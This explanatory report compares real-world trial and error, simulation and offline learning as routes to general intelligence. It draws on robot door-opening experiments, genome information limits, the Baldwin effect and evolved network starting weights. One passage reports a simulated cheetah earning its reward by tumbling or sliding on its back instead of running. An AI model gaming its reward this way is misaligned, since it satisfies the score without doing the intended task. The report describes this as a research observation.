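# Real-world trial and error in general intelligence, compared with simulated and offline learning

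## What are trial and error, simulated experience and offline learning?

Trial and error is learning from the outcomes of one's own actions. Animals learn this way when they forage, hunt or take their first steps. Biological evolution is a related process over a far longer span, in which organisms vary and the variants that leave more offspring spread. By contrast, developers trained the most broadly capable AI systems mostly on text and images that people had already made, and then had them practise, largely in artificial environments. Researchers disagree about how much this difference matters, partly because words like "experience" and "sample" mean different things in biology, robotics and language modelling.

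Door opening is a useful example for explaining these terms, because robotics groups have tried to teach it to robots through practice on real doors, practice in simulators and copying people.

### Action, outcome and reward

In reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of machine learning that studies trial and error, the robot acts in a loop. It has measurements of its current state, such as its joint angles and the position of the handle, and it takes an action, perhaps a set of joint velocities. The arm and the door move, and the robot receives new measurements and a reward, a number that scores the result by a rule that a person wrote. The robot chooses an action in each situation using a rule called the policy, which training adjusts to earn more reward.

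What counts is reward over time. Gu, Holly and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation with Asynchronous Off-Policy Updates*, trained robot arms to pull open a door using the standard discounted sum,

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and γ a number between 0 and 1. In their simulated tests γ was 0.98 and the arm acted 20 times a second, so a reward 2.5 seconds away counted for a little over a third of an immediate one. A policy trained on this sum can accept a small loss now (their rule charged for effort) in return for a larger gain when the door swings. Their rule also paid the robot for bringing its gripper near the handle, long before it had opened anything. With a bare signal of success or failure, they write, the task would have been substantially harder. A reward rule can carry a good deal of human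 knowledge into what looks like unaided practice.

Data from the loop are on-policy if they come from the policy being trained, and off-policy if they come from another policy, such as an earlier version of the same one, another robot's or a person's. Methods that directly estimate how a small change to the policy would change its reward usually need new on-policy attempts after each update, so they discard old ones. Gu and colleagues instead trained a network to predict the future reward that follows a given action in a given state, which let them reuse stored attempts many times.

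### Practising on the door

Real interaction means acting on the system the agent is ultimately meant to use, such as a physical door for the robot or the live website for a program that books flights.

In the experiment by Gu and colleagues, two arms practised at once and pooled their data. At first they moved about without reaching the handle. Then they occasionally touched it, and sometimes pulled it by accident. For a long time after that, the hook came to rest near the handle without opening the door, and then the arms learned a working policy fairly quickly. Training took about 2.5 hours, and the final policy opened the door in 20 consecutive trials. A single arm needed well over four hours to reach the same level.

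Real attempts use up time, equipment, energy and often human supervision, as Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI*, and a failure may break something or leave the robot stuck. Gu and colleagues capped the speed of every joint and confined the gripper to a spherical region, but still had to add safety rules for tasks involving contact. Practice can also cover too narrow a range of conditions. Gu and colleagues had no way to reposition the real door automatically between attempts, so it stayed in one place, with a sensor on its back to measure how far it had turned. The robot's perfect score was therefore for a single door in a single location.

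### Practising in a simulator

Simulated experience comes from acting in a program that stands in for the real system. This is still trial and error, because the outcomes depend on the learner's own actions. Engineers may write the program by hand, as with *DoorGym*, a simulator with randomised doors (Urakami, Hodgkinson and colleagues, 2019), or they may train a world model, which learns to predict what happens after an action.

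*Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer* (Xue, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a door-opening policy for a humanoid robot that was trained entirely in simulation. The policy succeeded 83% of the time on real doors that were not part of its training. Expert operators controlling the same robot through a virtual-reality headset succeeded 80% of the time, and novices 60%.

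A simulator can return to a saved moment, which is impossible in the physical world. Whenever a simulated robot reached a new stage of the task, such as gripping the handle, the program stored a snapshot from which later attempts could begin. Training reached every stage in about 1,700 rounds with 100 snapshots per stage, and in more than 4,000 rounds with ten. Without snapshots, training failed because the first clumsy grasps brought penalties for collisions and the policy gradually stopped touching the handle. The simulator also supplied exact door positions and contact forces to a "teacher" policy, which a second policy then learned to imitate from camera images alone.

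Simulated experience takes computation and engineering. Xue and colleagues wrote more than thirty reward terms and varied the doors' size, weight, hinges, latches, surfaces and lighting. A simulator can lack real-world features that its builders left out. When the team trained with plain grey surfaces, success on unseen doors was 5% to 20%, compared with 81% to 86% with the full range of textures and lighting.

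Some of a simulator's omissions are hard to foresee. *Practical Imitation Learning in the Real World via Task Consistency Loss* (Khansari, Ho and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulator that treated glass office doors as solid, while the robot's real depth camera detected the floor of the room behind the glass.

### Learning from recordings

Offline data are a fixed record, collected earlier by the learner or by others, that the learner cannot add to. The simplest way to use such a record is imitation, which trains the policy to output the action recorded in each situation. Offline RL also uses the recorded rewards, so it can in principle favour the better actions in a record that mixes good and bad ones.

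Khansari and colleagues recorded about 13.5 hours of people opening real doors by driving the robot with hand-held controllers, for a total of 2,068 openings. They added about 500 more that people performed in a simulator. The resulting policy succeeded in 72% of its attempts across familiar and unfamiliar rooms. This method is safe because the robot didn't have to learn by trial and error on doors, but people had to supply every example.

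Small errors compound. Opening a door once took up to 600 decisions. A policy that made one error per thousand decisions and never recovered would get through 600 of them only about 55% of the time. Real policies often do recover, but an error can put the robot in a position that no operator was ever in. The record then has no examples to guide it, and its next error is likely to be worse. Coverage is how well a fixed record includes the situations a good policy would meet and the actions it would take, and theorists have worked out how much coverage various methods need.

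A record may also lack the right measurements. *Improving Low-Cost Teleoperation* (2025) compared policies trained on 22 demonstrations per task, with and without readings of the forces on the arm. Adding the force readings raised success at opening a drawer from 62% to 93%, but on a task with a nut, success fell from 60% to 42%.

Data that leave out a cause can mislead a learner more subtly. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) gives the example of airline tickets. Prices and sales both rise in the holidays, so a learner whose data omit the season may conclude that higher prices always sell more tickets. A robot learning to open doors from records of people doing it could make the same kind of mistake. People pull harder on stiff doors, so if the records omit stiffness, the robot could conclude that pulling harder makes a door move less.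 A robot that could try a gentle pull and a hard one on the same door would soon get this right.

### Counting experience

Sample efficiency is how little experience a learner needs to reach a stated level of performance. The definition is meaningful only if the unit of experience is specified. The table compares the experiments above with one from *Adaptive Mobile Manipulation for Articulated Objects In the Open World* (Xiong, Mendonca and colleagues, 2024), which combined recordings with real practice on doors, drawers, cabinets and refrigerators.

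| Experiment | Real practice | Simulated practice | Human demonstrations | Result on real objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | 2.5 hours on each of two arms | None | None | 20 of 20, one door |
| Xue and colleagues | None | All training | None | 83%, unseen doors |
| Khansari and colleagues | None | None | 2,068 real, about 500 simulated | 72%, seen and unseen doors |
| Xiong and colleagues | 25 attempts per object, under an hour | None | 120 | 95%, eight new objects after practice |

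The robots, doors and tests differ too much for the table to show which method is best, and the ranking depends on which resource is counted. The humanoid trained in simulation is far ahead of the two arms on real practice, since it used none, but behind them on simulated steps, which the arms didn't use. Both the humanoid and the arms required fewer operators' hours than the policy trained on recordings.

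The same problem arises within a single experiment. Two arms learned in 2.5 hours what one arm learned in well over four. But the two arms used five robot-hours between them, so their advantage may disappear when measured that way. When Gu and colleagues ran the same learning method on a simulated door, it needed about 6,000 attempts of 15 seconds each, or 25 hours of simulated arm time. That is five times what the two real arms spent, though the simulated problem was harder because the door changed position between attempts. Whether 25 simulated hours are a lot depends on how fast the simulator runs and what the computing costs.

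World models create the same ambiguity in comparisons of algorithms. In *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) note that RL with a learned model typically needs fewer samples than RL without one, because it adds practice inside the model. It could turn out to be less efficient if the imagined steps, or the computation behind them, are also counted.

Data for language models is usually counted in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token of a large, mostly human-written corpus. Afterwards it can often learn a new task from a few examples, which looks very efficient if only those examples are counted but very inefficient if the pretraining corpus is counted too.

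The door robot of Xiong and colleagues also had a head start. Its average success rose from 50% to 95% with 25 attempts per object, but it already had the 120 demonstrations, a hand-designed set of motions (grasp, unlock, rotate, open), and ready-made vision models that located the handle. These are part of its prior, which is everything a learner brings to a task before its first sample, including structure, initial weights and learning rules. A prior that suits the task reduces the number of samples needed, while an unsuitable one can increase it. Any figure for sample efficiency therefore depends on when the counting starts as well as on the unit. For animals, the counting could start at birth or at the origin of life, for example.

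### Loops within loops

Evolution is the slowest loop of trial and error. Each organism is in effect one attempt, the outcome is how many descendants it leaves, and the genome carries the result to later generations. There is no reward signal of the kind an engineer would design. Machine learning researchers call this kind of slow search over learners an outer loop, and the learning each learner does in its lifetime the inner loop.

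Culture passes on the results of trial and error. Someone works out how a latch opens, other people copy it, and later generations skip the failed attempts. Learning within one lifetime is faster, and practice makes lasting changes in the nervous system. Adaptation within a single context is faster still, as when a person pushes a door, finds that it does not move, and pulls. Gao and colleagues make the same distinction between lasting change and adaptation within a context for robots, whose new observations can change the next action without changing the model's parameters. A language model does something comparable when it uses corrections given earlier in a conversation.

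Whatever a slower loop finds becomes part of the prior for a faster one. A person opening an unfamiliar door, for example, draws on all of these loops. They have hands and the ability to learn from evolution, know from their culture that handles turn, and practised their grip in childhood. They discover how stiff the hinge is in a second or two.

AI systems have a version of the same structure, in which training takes place within engineers' wider search over designs, but they also draw on the human one. The text used for pretraining is a product of culture and contains many results that people reached by trial and error, but usually few of their failures. A language model that has never acted still depends heavily on the attempts of people, whose brains evolved. Calling trial and error "necessary" for intelligence is therefore ambiguous, because a machine might need no evolutionary history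 of its own and still depend on ours.

In this report, general intelligence means competence across many unfamiliar tasks, including learning new ones. It comes in degrees, and a robot that opens every door in a building but can't learn anything else has very little of it.

One question is whether general intelligence requires the experience accumulated through evolution, or whether a learner could reach it starting with much less. Another is whether a learner gains most per sample from real interaction, simulation or a fixed record. The reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton expect agents' own experience to overtake human data as the main source of progress. Whether agents also learn more per sample from their own experience depends on what counts as a sample.

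## How much did evolution learn, and how much can a genome carry?

Nearly everything an animal inherits through evolution has to fit in its genome, which limits how much a newborn can gain from its ancestors' experience. Each letter in a genome is one of four chemical bases, so it takes two bits to specify. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, so it can hold at most about 6 billion bits, or 0.75 gigabytes. Popular accounts sometimes give 3 gigabytes, which is the size of a text file that uses one byte per letter.

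Much of the genome's capacity may hold nothing useful. Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, report that at least 7% of the human genome is under purifying selection, meaning small changes there usually reduce an organism's reproductive success. At two bits per DNA letter, that 7% comes to 49 megabytes, enough for the text of about 80 average-length English books. Some of that information concerns the liver, skin and immune system rather than the brain.

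Peck and Waxman call this way of counting naive, because purifying selection can preserve a letter that selection never put there. They illustrate the problem with the NK model, a mathematical model of evolution that starts from a random genome and accepts only improvements. If each letter affects fitness independently of the others, evolution eventually finds the best letter at every position, changing about three-quarters of them. If the effect of each letter depends on all the others, a genome of 5 million letters stops improving after about 17 changes. Any single change would then reduce fitness, so the naive method gives a total of 10 million bits, although nearly all the letters are as random as they were at the start. Real genomes lie between these extremes.

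The count could also be too low. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, point out that many traits depend on a large number of positions, each with an effect too small for biologists to detect selection on it. Together these positions could hold considerable information. The 49 megabytes is therefore a rough estimate, and only the 0.75-gigabyte upper limit is firm.

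### Wiring rules in place of a wiring diagram

A list of the brain's connections would be far larger than the genome. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador did the calculation, as part of an argument about innate behaviour, in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (2019). The human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between them. Picking out one neuron from 10¹¹ takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits, so a list of every synapse's target would need

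10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits.

That is about 600,000 times the genome's capacity, and it leaves out the strength of each connection. Even at one bit per synapse, the total would be about 17,000 times what the genome can hold.

A genome can specify every connection in a very small nervous system. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and a table with one bit for every possible connection between them would take about 91,000 bits. Its genome has room for that many times over, and worms of the same inbred strain have largely the same wiring. A mammal's genome is too small for such a table and can only supply rules that produce the wiring as the brain develops. For example, the rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can generate a grid of any size. Zador calls this restriction a "genomic bottleneck".

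He introduced the idea to explain how young animals can do so much with so little practice. Spiders can hunt from birth, and a colt can walk within hours. Rats avoid the smell of fox urine without learning that foxes are dangerous. Deer mice provide especially clear evidence because researchers could separate inheritance from upbringing. Closely related species dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and pups raised by another species still dig like their biological parents.

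Natural selection favours this kind of head start. Zador imagines a species that has 98% of its adult ability at birth, and a competitor that starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up. If the two are otherwise alike, the first will outcompete the second, because more of its young survive and they can breed sooner. Learning is an advantage when useful information changes too quickly for evolution to encode it in genes. A fruit-eating animal might inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local fruit grows.

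Many abilities are partly innate and partly learned. Rats have "place cells", neurons that become active when the animal is in a particular location, and these begin to form a map the first time a pup explores outside the nest. The tendency to make maps is innate, but each map depends on where the rat has been. Monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces when they first see them, and then learn to recognise individuals.

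Zador concludes that most animal behaviour is innate rather than the product of clever learning. His examples show that complicated behaviour can pass through the genomic bottleneck, but not what share of behaviour does. He treats humans as an outlier because we spend longer learning than perhaps any other animal. A neural network that starts from random weights has to acquire during training what an animal gets from both evolution and its own lifetime, so he suggests that "supervised evolution" would be as accurate a name for this training as "supervised learning".

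### How fast selection can add information

The size of the genome limits how much evolution could have stored, and there may also be a limit on how quickly evolution could have stored it. The only feedback from each life is the number of offspring. Zador estimates that evolution has drawn on the lives of "countless quadrillions" of individuals. If just one quadrillion lives had filled the human genome to capacity, each would have contributed about 6 millionths of a bit on average, so evolution's sample efficiency is extremely low when each life counts as one sample.

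In the simplest model, the limit depends on how many offspring survive to breed. Suppose that each pair of parents has 16 offspring and only 2 survive, an example that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky used in *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*. The surviving fraction, f, is 1/8. Even if survival depends entirely on genes, no genotype can become more than eight times as common in one generation. Each bit corresponds to a factor of two, so selection supplies at most

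log₂(1/f) = log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

Accidental deaths reduce the figure, because they provide no information about which genes are better.

The geneticist Motoo Kimura had made a related calculation in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961). He found that the rate at which a population gains genetic information is proportional to the fitness it loses while better genes replace worse ones. Using a standard value for that loss, he estimated that higher animals had gained about 10⁸ bits, or 12.5 megabytes, in the 500 million years since the Cambrian period began, an average of a fifth of a bit per year. Worden's *A speed limit for evolution* (1995) also derives a strict limit on the rate of gain, typically a small fraction of a bit per generation for any given part of an organism's characteristics.

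Sexual reproduction can help a population gain information faster. In a simple model by the physicist David MacKay, a population gained up to about one bit per generation when mutation was the only source of variation. When parents also mixed their genes, the gain could be on the order of the square root of the genome's size in bits.

For example, suppose an animal has 10,000 genes, each with a helpful and an unhelpful form that are equally common. If parents' genes mix freely, a typical offspring has 5,000 helpful forms, give or take 50. Keeping the better half of the offspring raises the average by about 40. Mixing then restores the variation, so selection can add roughly another 40 in the next generation.

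These 40 helpful forms raise the chance of finding the helpful form of any given gene from 50% to only 50.4%. Over all 10,000 genes, that shift amounts to about half a bit in the simple model's sense, rather than 40 bits, and is within the one-bit limit for a population that keeps half its offspring. But the information grows with the square of the shift, so after ten generations it is about 46 bits, while the simple model allows only ten.

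MacKay's result relies on the assumption that the effects of genes simply add up. When fitness depends on particular combinations of genes, mixing can break up good combinations as well as create them.

Hledík and colleagues proved a more general limit. They define information by comparing evolution under selection with what mutation and chance would have produced without it. If ψ(g) is the probability of finding genotype g with selection, and φ(g) is the probability without it, the information in bits is

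D = Σ ψ(g) log₂[ψ(g)/φ(g)],

where the sum runs over all genotypes. If selection makes one particular letter certain at a position where all four would have been equally likely, D is 2 bits. If it only makes that letter somewhat more likely, D is a fraction of a bit.

They apply the same measure to the state of the whole population, and show that

information gained per generation ≤ kNC.

Here N is the size of the population, and k is 1 for asexual reproduction or 2 when selection acts on both parents. C measures how much fitness varies within the population. When a fraction f of the offspring survive and then breed equally, C is log₂(1/f), which is the limit in the simplest model. The new limit is N or 2N times higher than that.

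The difference arises because selection influences the choice of every parent in the population. Most earlier derivations also ignored chance. In a population of N, even a new mutation with no effect on fitness has a 1/N chance of eventually spreading to the whole population. Selection strong enough to spread a new mutation in a single generation gains only one bit for each bit of C it uses. Weak selection over many generations raises the mutation's chances only slightly, but gains up to N bits for each bit of C.

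Hledík and colleagues give a numerical case with an effective population of 10,000, sexual reproduction and C = 0.03, which is equivalent to removing about 2% of offspring because of their genes. The limit is then

2 × 10,000 × 0.03 = 600 bits per generation.

Over a million generations this comes to 600 million bits, or 75 megabytes, which is 10% of the genome's capacity. The simplest model would allow only 30,000 bits, less than 4 kilobytes. Hledík and colleagues think it unlikely that evolution reached the higher figure, because selection on some genes was probably strong and therefore inefficient, and changing conditions could have reversed earlier gains. The two limits differ by a factor of 20,000, so these calculations are a poor guide to how much information human ancestors' genomes gained.

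Mutations continually introduce errors, so selection must also preserve the information already in the genome. Yudkowsky argued that mammals could maintain at most about 25 megabytes of genetic information. According to *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)*, he assumed about one bit of selection per generation and one mutation per 10⁸ letters, so selection could protect about 10⁸ letters. An addendum to *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* reports that a simulation with sexual reproduction failed to match the predicted limit.

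Later theory also points to a higher figure. Hledík and colleagues simulated a population of 40 individuals with 1,000 relevant positions in the genome. Weak selection maintained 88 bits in total, or 0.088 bits per position, with very little loss of fitness. For typical populations, their formula for weak selection allows more information than the genome can hold, so genome size or complications such as interactions between genes probably set the limit.

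### Putting a neural network through the bottleneck

None of these calculations shows that a short code can produce a useful brain. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi, Zador and colleagues (2024) tested the idea by using a small artificial neural network to generate the weights of a large one. Weights are the numbers that set the strength of each connection, and a network's abilities depend mainly on them.

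Each neuron in the large network has a binary label, loosely modelled on the molecules that help determine which real neurons connect. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the weight of the connection between them. Running it on every pair produces all the large network's weights, much as development produces a brain from a genome.

The researchers alternated between training the large network briefly on its task and training the small one to reproduce the resulting weights. Each new round started the large network from the small network's approximation. After 500 rounds in the image experiments, they tested the large network with the generated weights, before any further training. The table gives the results for two standard tests, recognising handwritten digits and sorting small colour photographs into ten categories. Random guessing would score 10% on either.

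| Task | Parameters in large network | Parameters in small network | Compression | Accuracy before training | Accuracy of an ordinary trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 636,010 | 1,973 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Digits | 636,010 | 613 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs | 1,369,738 | 14,958 | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| Photographs | 1,369,738 | 3,798 | 361-fold | 56% | 89% |

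When the researchers shuffled the generated weights of the digit network, its initial accuracy fell to chance, so the result depended on the arrangement of the weights, not just their typical size. The method also worked for reinforcement learning. In the video game *BeamRider*, a 3.3-million-parameter network kept nearly all its skill when compressed about 3,500-fold.

Transfer to new tasks was less consistent. The code for recognising digits slightly slowed a network learning to recognise clothing, but the code for photographs helped with pictures of house numbers. Copying all the original weights cut training from about 20 passes through the data to one, and weights generated from the code did equally well with 92 times fewer parameters to pass on. With only the first layer transferred, which responds to simple visual features, the compressed version reached 50% accuracy in 3.2 passes,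 compared with 4.8 for a direct copy. Transferring only the last two layers, whose features were specific to the original photographs, made learning slower than starting from random weights.

Compression also affected how a simulated cheetah ran. Without it, the cheetah often earned its reward by tumbling or sliding on its back. With roughly fivefold compression, it learned only ordinary running. When the researchers increased gravity by 50%, the compressed version performed badly at first but improved much faster than a direct copy of the uncompressed network, which had to unlearn the tumbling and sliding.

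These experiments show that compact codes exist for some skills, but not that evolution could find them, because Shuvaev and colleagues used gradient descent, which calculates how to adjust each parameter to reduce the error. Their small network also copied weights that the large one had learned, whereas animals don't write what they learn into their genes. The researchers acknowledge both differences.

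The compression is also much less than a human brain would need. Shuvaev and colleagues estimate that a list of the connections in the human cortex would take 100,000 to a million times as much information as the genome holds. Some compression was to be expected, because trained networks usually contain a lot of redundancy. Engineers can often delete 90% of a network's parameters with little loss of accuracy.

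### What a short message can hold

A genome can pass on any pattern of connections that a short enough set of rules can generate. This includes an architecture, such as one basic circuit repeated across the cortex. Convolutional networks similarly apply the same small set of weights across an entire image. Learning rules can be just as compact, since one rule for strengthening or weakening a synapse can apply to billions of them. A genome can also specify reward signals, such as finding some smells attractive and others unpleasant, and reflexes, such as a mouse's defensive reaction to a looming shadow.

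A genome can't pass on a full set of weights learned over a lifetime unless those weights follow a simple pattern. An artificial network with a billion 16-bit weights takes up 2 gigabytes, nearly three times the capacity of the human genome. What a person knows of their own language or the streets of their town has to come from experience. Zador gives an extreme example of a short instruction with a complicated result: given the rules of Go, find the network that plays it best. Carrying out that instruction takes an enormous amount of computation.

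Even if evolution's message is short, engineers may find it hard to write a replacement. A short program can take a huge number of guesses to find, depending on how much feedback each guess gives. Someone trying to guess a 100-bit password who learns only whether each complete guess is right may need up to 2¹⁰⁰ guesses, or about 10³⁰. If each guess also revealed how many bits were correct, they could find the same password in about 100 guesses by changing one bit at a time.

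In the NK model, similarly, small improvements lead all the way to the best genome when letters act independently, but the search gets stuck almost immediately when every letter depends on all the others. The number of attempts needed to find a program like the one in the human genome therefore depends on how many useful intermediate steps lead to it, and on how much the searcher learns from each attempt. Evolution learned very little from each one. Engineers who can calculate gradients, or who already know something about how brains work, might need far fewer attempts, but we can't work out how many from the size of the genome.

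## Does an evolved starting point make later learning faster?

Researchers can test whether an inherited starting point helps a learner by running evolution (the outer loop) and learning (the inner loop) together on a computer. Each learner trains from the starting point it inherited, and its score after training determines how many offspring it leaves. If evolution provides a useful head start, later generations should need less training than earlier ones.

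Engineers usually start neural networks with random weights, so ordinary machine learning can't settle whether an evolved starting point makes later learning faster. The philosopher Daniel Grimmer points out that random weights make the networks blank slates by design, so their success is not a fair test of whether minds need innate structure.

### One correct network in a million

In 1896 the psychologist James Mark Baldwin suggested that learning could steer evolution even if parents don't pass on what they learn. Half an instinct may be useful to an animal only if it can learn the other half, in which case selection favours the half-instinct. But learning takes time and energy and involves mistakes, as Turney explains in *How to Shift Bias*, so in a stable environment selection then favours descendants that have less to learn. Over many generations, a learned behaviour can become innate.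 Biologists call this the Baldwin effect.

Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, simulated a deliberately extreme case. Each organism's brain has 20 possible connections, with one gene for each. A gene of type 1 makes the connection, type 0 leaves it out, and type ? leaves the decision to learning. Only one of the 2²⁰ (about a million) possible networks is useful, which we can take to be the one with all 20 connections. A population of 1,000 produces 50,000 organisms in 50 generations. If each organism had a random network, there would be about a 5% chance that any of them had the useful one.

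Learning in this model is also guesswork. Each organism tries up to 1,000 random settings of its undecided connections and stops if it finds the correct network. If that takes g guesses, its fitness is

F = 1 + 19 × (1,000 − g)/1,000.

An organism born with the correct network has a fitness of 20. One that never finds it has a fitness of 1, as does any organism with even one 0, because guessing cannot correct that gene.

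In the first generation, half the genes are ? and the rest are divided equally between 1 and 0. The chance that an organism has no 0 at all is 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, so only about three of the first thousand could possibly succeed. For an organism with no 0, the formula gives these averages:

| Genes correct at birth | Genes left to learning | Chance of success in 1,000 guesses | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
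| 0 | 20 | 0.1% | 1.0 |
| 5 | 15 | 3% | 1.3 |
| 10 | 10 | 62% | 7.9 |
| 15 | 5 | Almost 100% | 19.4 |
| 20 | 0 | Correct at birth | 20.0 |

Without learning, an organism with 19 correct genes is no fitter than one with none, so selection can't favor partial progress toward the full set of 20. With learning, each additional correct gene halves the number of combinations left to try, which raises average fitness. Selection can then favor organisms with more correct genes before any has all 20. Hinton and Nowlan compare evolution with learning to searching for a needle in a haystack while someone tells you when you are getting close.

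The 0 genes soon disappeared from the simulated population. After 50 generations, about 55% of the genes were 1 and 45% were ?, and Turney puts the average organism's fitness at about 11.6. The remaining ? genes declined slowly because replacing them adds little fitness when few are left. Replacing the last five with 1s adds only 0.6. Learning helps evolution get close to a solution, but it also weakens the pressure to make the whole solution innate.

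### How much did learning help?

Hinton and Nowlan reported that evolution without learning never solved the problem. They argued that even if the correct genome appeared, mating would break it up before it could spread. Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari (2014), in *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution*, showed that this argument is mistaken.

In the simulation, each offspring takes the first part of its genome from one parent and the rest from the other, with the break at a random point. If the first parent has the perfect genome and the second has a random one, about 1 in 19 offspring is perfect, averaged over all possible breaks. This can happen when the break falls near the end, because the second parent then contributes only one or two genes, which may be correct by chance. The perfect parent is 20 times as fit as the others, so it mates about 20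 times as the first parent and has 20/19 perfect offspring, slightly more than one. It mates about as often as the second parent, which brings the total to about two. The perfect genome therefore tends to spread once it appears.

Santos and colleagues ran the simulation without learning and with half the genes correct at the start. The perfect genome took over in 17% of populations of 1,000 and in almost all populations of about 10,000.

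Two of the same researchers, Fontanari and Santos (2017), later found a case in which learning seems to matter enormously. In *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, they gave non-learning organisms the same mix of genes that Hinton and Nowlan had used, with only a quarter correct. The perfect genome took over in about one in 10 million attempts, compared with 17% of attempts with organisms that could learn.

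This comparison puts the organisms that can't learn at a disadvantage. For them a ? is as bad as a 0, so three-quarters of their genes are useless at the start. When they started with half their genes correct instead, they succeeded as often as the learners, in 17% of runs. In the successful runs, the perfect genome took an average of 174 generations to spread to the whole population without learning, and about 2,000 with it. But with learning, much of the population performed well within 50 generations, long before the solution was innate.

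The result also depends on the settings. An organism with ten undecided genes has 1,024 combinations to try, so a limit of 1,000 guesses suits it well. Santos and colleagues found that with 30 genes and the same limit, even an unlimited population would need more than 1,000 generations.

Counting guesses also changes the comparison. A thousand organisms with a thousand guesses each can make a million guesses per generation, nearly as many as there are possible networks. Hinton and Nowlan claimed that a guess could be almost as useful to evolution as a new organism, but Santos and colleagues estimate that in this model one organism is worth about ten guesses. Learning could still be more efficient, since a guess usually takes far fewer resources than an organism's whole life.

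Random guessing is a crude kind of learning, and *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks* doesn't count it as learning. Hinton and Nowlan expected better learning methods to strengthen their case. They also acknowledged that their organisms must be able to recognise the correct network when they find it, an ability that evolution would have to provide first.

Learning also helped in a simulation that modelled it more realistically. In *The Effects of Learning in Morphologically Evolving Robot Systems* (2021), robots that learned during a simulated infancy needed eight generations to reach speeds that robots without learning reached in 21. Learning reduced the number of generations needed but added practice to each one.

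### Evolving a network's starting weights

These experiments test whether learning helps evolution. In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, Midler and Vazquez (2026) tested the reverse. They looked for an inductive bias, a tendency to learn some things more readily than others, in the starting weights of small neural networks.

Each network inherited its parent's starting weights with small random changes, was trained by gradient descent, and was then tested. The best three networks in each generation became the parents of the next. They passed on the weights they had before training, so no network inherited anything its parent had learned.

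In one task, the networks learned the properties of plants and animals, for example that a canary can fly. Each network made 100 training passes through the data in its lifetime, and evolution ran for 4,000 generations. The researchers then trained networks from different generations until they were more than 99% accurate. Networks with random starting weights needed 1,597 passes on average, and those from the last generation needed 148, so evolution had made learning about 11 times faster.

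This advantage didn't show in the networks' performance before the final training. Their error had stayed level or risen over the 4,000 generations. The results were similar on a second task, balancing a pole on a moving cart. The evolved networks kept the pole up for about five time steps, no better than untrained networks. Networks produced by evolution alone or gradient descent alone reached the maximum of 1,000. But in randomly chosen situations, the evolved networks pushed the cart in the same direction as the successful networks more often than expected by chance. Likewise, a newborn animal may have inherited more than its abilities at birth show.

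Evolution also changed the order of learning. Ordinary networks learned to distinguish plants from animals before birds from fish, but the late-generation networks separated all the categories at about the same time. One of the paper's reviewers suggests that evolution had simply pushed the internal representations of all the items apart, which made the problem easier for gradient descent.

The journal *eLife* published *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* with an editorial assessment. The assessment calls the study useful but the evidence incomplete, and says it is unclear how far the models differ from earlier ones. The public reviews explain why. One reviewer asked for a comparison without selection, in which the researchers would train a network briefly, add noise and repeat. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the speed-up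 came from selection. The same reviewer objected that a genome is unlikely to carry a complete set of weights.

The other reviewer considered the method a rediscovery of ES-MAML, a variant of model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML). Both look for starting weights that a few steps of training can adapt to a new task, but MAML searches with gradients and ES-MAML with an evolutionary method. The reviewer also suspected that the results depend heavily on how much training each generation receives. The method becomes ordinary evolution with no training and ordinary gradient descent with enough training, and both of those solve the tasks.

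The speed-up was also on the task that the networks' ancestors had evolved to learn, so it may not extend to anything else. And it was expensive. If every generation had 100 networks, evolution used

100 networks × 100 passes × 4,000 generations = 40 million passes

to save each later learner about 1,450. Nearly 28,000 later learners would have to benefit before the total number of passes broke even. Evolution can easily spread its costs over that many descendants, but an engineer who wants a single network can't.

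### Evolving a body

A well-designed body can also make learning easier. In *Embodied Intelligence via Learning and Evolution*, Gupta, Savarese and colleagues (2021) evolved simulated animals made of a head and up to ten limbs. The animals inherited only their bodies, so each began with a random neural network and learned to control its body by reinforcement learning over 5 million interactions with its environment. The researchers then chose four animals at random, and the one with the highest reward at the end of training produced a mutated offspring.

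Within ten generations, the best animals needed half as much training as before to reach a fixed standard. In one lineage, an eighth-generation animal matched its first-generation ancestor's final performance with a fifth of the training. Selection was based only on performance at the end of training, not on learning speed. According to Gupta and colleagues, bodies that used less energy were quicker to learn to control and performed better once trained, so selecting for final performance also produced faster learners. Stability probably helped too. For instance, some bodies evolved a symmetrical pair of front limbs in place of a single one, which left the network with less balancing to learn.

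Here the advantage did carry over to new tasks. Some of the animals had evolved on flat ground, and others on rough ground where they also had to push a box to a target. The researchers gave the best bodies from each group new random networks and trained them on eight other tasks, such as climbing a slope and handling a ball. The bodies from the harder environment did better on seven of the eight. With training cut to 1 million interactions, those bodies did better on all eight, by a wider margin.

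A body can also fit through a very narrow genomic bottleneck. This simulation allows about 10¹⁸ bodies, so about 60 bits are enough to specify one. But the researchers had already built much of what helps learning into the set of possible bodies. For example, they required every body to be symmetrical, which makes balancing easier. Even the random bodies in the first generation learned fairly well.

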